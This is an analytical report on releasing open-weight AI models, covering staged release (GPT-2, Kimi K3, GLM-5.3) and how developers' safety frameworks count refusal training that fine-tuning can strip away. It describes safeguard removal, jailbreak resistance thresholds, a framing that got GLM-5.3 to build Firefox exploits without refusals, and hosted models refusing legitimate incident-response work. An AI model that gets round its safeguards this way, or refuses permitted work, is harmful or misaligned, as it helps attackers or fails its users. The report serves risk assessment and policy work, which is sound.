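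The absence of attributed attacks does count against the most extreme predictions. Suppose GLM-5.3 had contributed to 100 serious attacks in the six weeks between the release of its weights and Lambert's post, and investigators had publicly named the model in one case in ten. The expected number of named cases would be 10, and the chance of seeing none, if the cases were independent, would be:

e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

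With five serious attacks instead of 100, the expected number in the six weeks is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none rises to e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61. Six weeks without a serious attack therefore make a large number of such attacks very unlikely, but are compatible with a handful.

The one-in-ten figure may be too high. Someone who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with the developer, victims may take months to notice an intrusion, and the evidence they find may not identify the model. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, Lambert also argued that public reports attribute most AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But companies that host closed models can see misuse on their servers and report it. Nobody can observe the use of open-weight models in a similar way, so the comparison is biased in favour of open-weight models.

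The claim about Mythos is harder to test. Anthropic gave selected defenders access in April, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The defenders had about four and a half months to work on the flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A quiet September after that much preparation doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had got the same abilities in April, with no head start for defenders.

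Fasano and colleagues' warning was also narrower than the one Lambert was answering. They wrote that attackers had gained capabilities, which can be true before anyone uses them in a serious attack. Lambert's argument applies more directly to claims like podcaster Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

### Incidents since then

Reports of attackers using AI agents have continued, but few settle whether the claim about GLM-5.3's weights is true. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. They found them before the weights were public, so the attack isn't evidence for or against the claim.

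Two more cases appeared in October. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, using AI to break into systems and steal data while a person approved its actions. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. Counting the harm as added risk from a modified open-weight model would require knowing which model the agent ran on, whether anyone had removed that model's refusals, and whether the attack would have failed without it, and signs of an agent are not enough to establish any of these.

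In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser after developers had published a fix but before users received it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers told the model the work was a security exercise and met no refusals, so an attacker might not need a copy with its safeguards removed to do the same.

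The $1,000 figure excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on preparation and earlier tests. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which fixed it.

By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the original argument but was "nervous" about it. So many critical software flaws had come to light that people were calling the month "Black October", and hackers had just attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at considerable cost. But Lambert still thought the word suited people who had already expected a difficult time, as Lambert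 had. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, however, because a flaw that defenders find and fix counts the same as one that attackers find.

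## What staged release can still achieve

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse and study the risks. A developer has little control once the weights are public and someone has stripped the refusals, so most of the benefit of a delay has to come before then.

### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019. The company published the weights of the 124-million-parameter version in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest model's weights. OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities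 and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aims more specifically as testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 didn't rely on any safeguard lasting, because the model had no trained refusals. OpenAI could see what people did with the weights of a smaller version before it published a larger one. It also gave four research groups access to the largest version before release. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning GPT-2 could make it write propaganda for several ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest.

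By November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and it expected more misuse once text generators became more reliable and coherent. Nine months without strong signs of misuse of a weak model are therefore poor evidence about stronger models.

The delay did less to improve defences. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it released with the largest model caught about 95% of that model's text. If it also misclassified 5% of human writing, a website checking a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

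OpenAI published the largest weights anyway. Other developers had released bigger models by then, but OpenAI said it finished the staged release to give the field a complete test case. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also staged the release of a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Kimi K3's eleven days

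Moonshot also opened access to Kimi K3 in steps. In July 2026 it offered hosted access eleven days before it published the weights. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes the gap as time to settle technical details with the companies that would host the model and with maintainers of open-source software, not as a safety measure.

On the first day, Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page where they would appear, showed a countdown. The American and British testers published their findings on day seven, and the weights followed four days later, on schedule. The announcement hadn't named any test result that would delay the release, so outsiders could test the model but had no clear way to affect its release.

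According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for hosted access after three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. That may have kept out some people who wanted to study the model.

### Four purposes of a delay

One purpose is to learn how people misuse a model. This doesn't require safeguards that last, because the developer does its watching while it still runs the service, but it does take time. If a kind of misuse turns up once a month on average, the chance of seeing it within eleven days is:

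1 − e^(−11/30) ≈ 0.31

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Hosted use is also an imperfect guide to how people will use a model once its weights are released, because anyone who plans to remove its refusals has a reason to wait until then.

A developer may also want to fix the model before publishing it. If the model flatters users or makes careless mistakes, a fix should last, because few people want to undo it. But extra refusal training lasts only until someone posts a copy without refusals, at least for people who look for one.

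Staged release can still give defenders time to repair software. This benefit doesn't depend on the model's safeguards, because a flaw that users have patched stays patched whatever anyone does to the weights.

Keeping the option not to release is most valuable when the developer expects its safeguards to fail. The weights have to stay secret until then, and Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before their public release. The developer also has to leave the decision open. Moonshot set a release date for K3 in advance, as Z.ai did when it held GLM-5.3 back for about two weeks. OpenAI was less committed in August 2019, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model could change its plans for the largest version.

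DeepSeek added staged release to its rules in December 2026. Approval to host a model no longer counts as approval to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company must test candidates for open release with the hosted service's safeguards removed. DeepSeek can't publish the weights of models in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

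### Whom a delay holds up

Delaying a release can do harm if it holds up defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey models this with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with few resources.

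Commey compares four policies: controlled access only, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The value *W* of each policy is:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The formula adds up the benefits *b* minus the harm *H* over time, discounting later moments at the rate *ρ*. It then subtracts a one-off amount *I* for irreversible losses, such as those that follow from being unable to recall the weights. Harm grows with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries can do and what defenders can do, and opportunistic misuse adds to that harm.

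Withholding changes that gap according to how quickly each group finds a substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the shares still without a substitute are:

sophisticated adversaries: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39

defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50

Immediate release would therefore have newly equipped 39% of those adversaries and 50% of the defenders. It would also have equipped nearly all the opportunistic adversaries, who have few other ways to get such a model.

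Withholding a model helps most when irreversible losses would be large, opportunistic misuse would be severe, and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It does more harm than good when those adversaries already have an equivalent model and many independent defenders would have used the withheld one well.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32%.

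The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards. In the baseline, the safeguards still deter a constant 62% of opportunistic misuse. In practice, that share would probably fall once ready-made modified copies were easy to find, which would strengthen the case for delay.

### What defenders can finish in the time

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as:

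P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, *λ* is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline uses *λ* = 0.95 and *μ* = 2.5, which means defenders take 146 days on average. The last column of the table assumes they take an average of 30 days.

| Time available | Corresponding case | Chance of finishing, 146-day average | Chance of finishing, 30-day average |
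|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Weights public, refusals not yet removed | 1% | 6% |
| 11 days | Kimi K3's hosted period | 7% | 30% |
| 14 days | Z.ai's planned hold | 9% | 37% |
| 4 months | Lower estimate of closed models' lead in hacking | 50% | 92% |
| 7 months | Higher estimate of that lead | 63% | 93% |

The figures for Kimi K3 overstate the defenders' head start, because Moonshot opened the service to the public and attackers could start on the same day. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first.

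Two days is enough to install an existing fix or take an exposed system offline. In eleven to fourteen days, a capable team might scan its most important code, confirm the worst flaws and finish a few urgent repairs. Several months could be enough to find flaws, write and test fixes, and get customers to install them, though some old equipment would never be updated. Commey lists the time from access to working protection as one of six inputs to the model that nobody has measured.

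### Stages between hosted access and open weights

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give people more access than a chat service does without releasing the weights. One is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's servers. A developer preparing for open release would typically not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. The developer would see how people might alter the weights, which it can't learn from an ordinary hosted service, and could still shut down a dangerous version.

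Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the user's computer and keeps the rest on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and it isn't well understood how much harder this becomes with larger models. Splitting also slows the model down, because the two parts must communicate for every piece of text the model generates. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 pieces would take an extra 50 seconds.

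Hardware locking ties a model to approved secure chips, which less well-funded developers may not be able to afford. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data, would let a developer publish an encrypted model that users could run only if the developer encrypted every input. Existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful only in niche cases, if at all.

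Developers can still offer monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, the three options in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company, which itself publishes open-weight models, would widen access only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety.

The choice of early users matters too. A developer might cut off a tester who publishes unflattering results, or testers might fear that it would. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access.

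### What waiting costs

While the weights are withheld, researchers lose the most direct way to study a model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out on launch day that developers couldn't yet inspect, modify or run K3 themselves. They therefore couldn't measure how easily its refusals could be removed. Sharing the weights privately with selected testers would solve this, but each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for such sharing in 2019.

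Small defenders may lose more, because developers tend to choose partners they already know. In the baseline, Commey assumes that an early-access programme has about half the defensive reach of open weights, and that controlled access has less than a fifth.

Hosted models can refuse legitimate work, so Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted services and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work those services reject. Commey suggests that companies could also offer identified emergency responders a special mode, with logging and later review.

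Delaying a model's release can become pointless if a rival releases a similar one. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had published a version as large as OpenAI's biggest. Competition was faster in 2026. If Moonshot had held K3's weights for four months after announcing it, Z.ai would still have published GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, on day 40. For the remaining 12 weeks, Moonshot would have kept K3 from researchers and defenders while doing little to stop attackers who could run GLM-5.3.

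A government could reduce this problem by reviewing competing models under the same rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that China is moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models for security and restricting the most sensitive ones to domestic use. Such a review could hold back models from several Chinese developers at once, but it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

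## What frontier safety frameworks assume about lasting safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. The best-known frameworks come from companies that keep their strongest models on their own servers, where safeguards stay in place until the company changes them. DeepSeek's December 2026 rules treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from hosting it, a distinction few developers make so clearly.

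### Where the argument breaks

Most frameworks follow the same reasoning. The developer decides which capabilities would make a model a severe risk, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It then tests the model for them, usually without safeguards. If the model has such a capability, the developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and releases the model if that risk is acceptable.

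Testers can measure a model's abilities in this way whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. But if the developer then subtracts the effect of the safeguards, the result is accurate only for people who keep using the version that has them.

Let R be the risk without safeguards, s the share of that risk the safeguards prevent while they are in place, and q, as before, the share of would-be misusers who obtain a modified copy. If the safeguards do nothing for people who have such a copy, the remaining risk is:

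R × (1 − s × (1 − q))

Take an invented model with a risk of 12, just over a limit of 10, and refusals that prevent 80% of the harm. On a hosted service q is 0, and the remaining risk is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, well within the limit. If the developer publishes the weights and nine in ten misusers get a modified copy, it is:

12 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 11.04

The refusals now reduce the risk by 8% instead of 80%, so the model is over the limit. It would stay within the limit only if fewer than about 79% of misusers got a modified copy.

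A model that is below the threshold even without refusals avoids this problem, which is why OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss didn't depend on the refusals lasting.

### What three developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the latest published version, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new one was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026.

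| Developer | Version | Open weights | Does trained refusal count as a safeguard? | Tests under hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Publishing the weights of an existing model can trigger a new review | Yes, if it withstands jailbreaks | Calls for fine-tuning to measure ability; the main text doesn't ask whether refusals survive it |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Allowed if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks | Yes | Not required |
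| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Assumes that attackers can retrain the model | Yes, with example pass marks | Required to measure ability; Meta also considers such attackers when it tests safeguards |

### Counting refusals

OpenAI lists three claims a developer might make to show that malicious users can't cause severe harm with a model: the model is robust, meaning that users can't get the dangerous ability out of it; monitoring catches misusers in time; or only people the developer trusts have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two. OpenAI's example of robustness is a model that refuses harmful tasks and withstands jailbreaks, but people with the weights can remove those refusals. Data filtering could still support a claim of robustness if it kept the model from ever learning the dangerous skill.

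OpenAI's recent experience suggests that a strong hosted model's safeguards may depend heavily on the company's servers. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. According to Constantin, the new monitoring for Astra adds about 20% in computing overhead. Someone running a downloaded model would have no reason to accept that overhead.

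Google DeepMind is the most explicit about the weakness of trained safeguards, writing that releasing the weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". But it also lists safety training, alongside monitoring and user verification, among the measures that can reduce the risk from a dangerous model. Its reviewers may consider how likely people are to deactivate the safeguards, so they could give refusals little credit in an open release, but the rules don't require them to.

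Meta gives example thresholds for biology using BioTIER, a set of dangerous requests from SecureBio. To be acceptable for release, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical collection of attacks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for riskier models or releases. A modified model can fall far below 40%. In Young's tests, which used a different set of requests, one modified public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of them.

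### Testing what an attacker could make

Fine-tuning can answer two different questions before release: how dangerous someone could make the model, and whether its refusals would survive the attempt.

OpenAI's framework addresses how dangerous a model could become. Under it, evaluators should approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses. The framework gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example of adapting the test to the release. OpenAI applied this approach to gpt-oss four months later.

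Google DeepMind tries to give a model suitable tools, computing power and "other augmentations" during its tests. Those augmentations could include fine-tuning, but the company doesn't commit to fine-tuning the models it tests, even those whose weights it plans to publish.

Before publishing a model's weights, Meta trains the model further in dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. When judging whether safeguards are strong enough for an open release, Meta also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through more training.

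Meta's tests of hacking ability start with simple puzzles and allow a model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no special safeguards against hacking. A model that solves 75% or more in any category is provisionally rated "high" risk, and Meta won't deploy it in that form until it has run harder tests. The model keeps the high rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. For an open release, Meta repeats the tests after fine-tuning, so a model rated moderate as a hosted service could be rated high when offered for download.

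Read strictly, Meta's rules would stop it from publishing a high-risk model whose only safeguard is refusal training, since no known refusal training reliably survives fine-tuning. But Meta chooses which attacks belong in the "typical" collection, which leaves some room for a looser reading.

Meta also changed its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release", in the first version of its framework (February 2025), to "Deploy with mitigations". More models may now get a high rating, because a model only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to be uniquely responsible for making one possible.

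Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta says its standards apply equally to open and closed releases.

### Guarding weights that the developer plans to publish

All three companies require stronger protection against theft once a model becomes dangerous. This requirement is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets the same file a thief would steal.

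Google DeepMind recommends security strong enough to resist insiders and well-resourced criminal groups for models that reach its critical thresholds in biology, hacking or manipulation. As an exception, a model can also meet the security condition if the company decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The company must still find that its other safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and in doing so it may consider that rival models are equally capable and poorly protected.

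*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The exception for open release is a good example, since Google DeepMind gives no figure or test for deciding whether benefits outweigh risks.

Google's open-weight Gemma models may rarely reach this point, because the framework covers models whose abilities are near or above those of Google's other models, and the Gemma models are much smaller than Google's leading ones.

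OpenAI requires strong security for any model rated High, the level below Critical. The main text of its framework doesn't explain how a model could meet that requirement once its weights are public. The simplest reading is that OpenAI wouldn't publish the weights of a model at that level.

### A framework for open weights

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has since worked with Concordia AI to develop recommendations for releases like its own. They published these in November as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai. The recommendations cover only models near the frontier in dangerous fields, so they would not apply to most open-weight releases.

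Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model | Anyone can run it anywhere, without oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | What matters is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights |
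| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use the model too |

A release is unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Deciding whether they do is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change even if the model does not. In the invented example, publishing the weights left a risk of 11.04, above the limit of 10. If defenders repaired enough vulnerable software to raise the limit to 12, the same release would be acceptable.

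Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like a model developer's, and note that ordinary users can download models the others have modified. This account fits the record of modified models well.

For these reasons, they recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. The size of the reduction should depend on what the developer measured. If it tested only the model as released, the threshold has to allow for whatever fine-tuning could add. If it has already tested a version trained to be as dangerous as possible, lowering the threshold by the same amount would count that danger twice. Some extra caution would still make sense, because nobody can monitor the model after release.

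The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights only if the risk is acceptable for both the original and likely modified versions, including "uncensored" ones. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

Developers usually point to a model's refusals, but under the green-zone condition they can't use those refusals to place the model in the green zone if other people could easily remove them.

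### Mitigations by stage

Developers can do little after release, so Tse and colleagues want them to do more beforehand and expect hosting sites to take over some of the work afterward.

| Stage | Main measures | Limits they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Users can supply the missing information |
| During development | Train the model to resist tampering; add external filters; explore encryption and hardware locks | Fine-tuning can undo the training; users can switch filters off; nobody has shown the other methods working at frontier scale |
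| At release | Choose between hosted, restricted and open access; publish test results | Nobody can recall published weights |
| After release | Trace modified copies; watermark outputs; have hosting sites check identities and monitor use | People can remove watermarks and hide where a copy came from |

They acknowledge that tamper-resistant training offers little assurance. In one case they cite, researchers defeated leading "unlearning" methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They therefore describe hostile fine-tuning before release as a necessary test and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also call for new tests whenever the developer changes how it releases a model, even if the model stays the same.

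Tse and colleagues regard data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, so they are too pessimistic when they write that safety training is the only protection that still applies once the weights are public.

### How GLM-5.3 would fare

The recommendations were published about three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so Z.ai didn't violate them. But Tse and colleagues present the release as an illustration of their approach, so it is reasonable to apply their own standards to it.

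They praise Z.ai for giving access to vetted security partners first, then widening hosted access, and then releasing the weights. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, the day it announced the model. Because that statement predates the release of the weights, it can show what Z.ai intended but not whether it had finished the evaluations by then.

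Z.ai's decision to hold GLM-5.3 back suggests that it didn't consider the model green on 14 August. For a full release to fit the framework, the model had to become green during the hold. Reducing its hacking ability or patching enough vulnerable software could have achieved this, but there is no public evidence of either. Stronger refusals wouldn't have been enough, because a green model has to be acceptably safe even without refusals.

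The most important missing evidence is a test by Z.ai of a modified version of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues don't cite one, though Z.ai may have run one privately. On the public record, GLM-5.3 looks like a yellow-zone model that Z.ai released in stages and eventually made fully open anyway.

The framework doesn't clearly prevent this. Tse and colleagues list staged release among the options for yellow-zone models but don't say what must be true before the last stage. If the last stage is publishing the weights, every earlier restriction ends there. A clearer rule would require the developer to show that the model had moved into the green zone before publishing them.

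### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to making durability a requirement. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers commit to safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. They must also take their release strategy into account. The chapter's list of possible safeguards includes filtering data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and initially keeping the weights off download sites.

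A developer could hardly meet that standard for a dangerous open-weight model with refusals alone. But "robust enough" is open to interpretation, and the chapter doesn't specify how many training steps or how much spending a safeguard must withstand.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers were on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show their compliance in another way.

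OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company follows the code and serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The European rules can also apply to people who modify a model. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or the systemic risk it poses legally becomes its provider. Removing refusals might qualify because of the added risk. Enforcing the rules seems feasible against a company selling access to a modified model, but would be much harder against an anonymous account that posts a copy and disappears.

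### One model under two frameworks

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that is just over the threshold for biology. As shipped, it refuses 92% of dangerous requests, but only 55% when testers use jailbreaks. Both figures exceed Meta's example pass marks of 80% and 40%.

In the first hypothetical case, the model still refuses 50% of the requests after the strongest fine-tuning attack that testers can devise. Under Meta's framework, the developer could argue that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate and publish the weights. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the model could be green if a modified version that still refused half the time posed an acceptable risk. If not, it would be yellow even though its refusals lasted.

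Now imagine that fine-tuning reduces the refusal rate to 3%. The model as shipped is exactly the same.

| What the developer finds | Under Meta's framework | Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals survive fine-tuning | It can publish the weights | Green if modified versions are acceptably safe |
| Refusals don't survive | It can offer a hosted version but not publish the weights | Yellow: restricted or staged access; red if the model crosses a red line |
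| It tested only jailbreaks | It might publish the weights, if its collection of attacks leaves out fine-tuning | The assessment is incomplete |

In the bottom row, which is the most worrying, the model passes at 55% because nobody ran the test it would have failed at 3%. A developer could follow the framework's example closely and still release a model whose safeguards are removed within days.

Under either framework, the developer could instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data and retrain the model. If even a fine-tuned version then stayed below the threshold, the developer could publish the weights without relying on refusals.

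### Rules that bind only those who adopt them

Critics of stricter rules can reply that such rules would restrain only careful developers. If a rival soon publishes an equally capable model, the careful company has lost customers and protected few people. Google DeepMind largely accepts this premise, writing that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

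OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

That last condition is hard to meet with open weights. If a rival publishes a model that never refuses, and OpenAI publishes an equally capable one whose refusals can be removed within a day, OpenAI's safeguards offer more protection against casual users but hardly any more against people determined to remove them. Taken seriously, the condition would let OpenAI loosen the rules for a hosted model but would rarely justify publishing the weights.

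As with marginal risk, the critics' reply is weaker when applied to the leading developer, because withholding a model that nobody else can match denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

Some stricter rules don't require withholding a model. A developer that tests a modified version and publishes the results can still release the weights on the same day as its rivals. The test costs money, but defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for, whatever other companies do. Of all the changes to existing frameworks, this one loses the least value if no other developer adopts it.

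Relatively few companies can build a leading open-weight model, so safety frameworks at a handful of them could cover most of the important releases. That makes Z.ai's part in the November recommendations and DeepSeek's new rules significant. But the recommendations don't commit Z.ai to anything, and a company may not follow even a framework it wrote itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes company frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

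Laws can bind companies that would not adopt a safety framework voluntarily. California and the EU already require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks, though a company can satisfy a duty to publish a framework by publishing a lenient one. Hosting sites can cover even more developers, because they can set conditions for every model they host, whoever made it. Tse and colleagues see these sites as one of the main points of control left after release, but note that restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.
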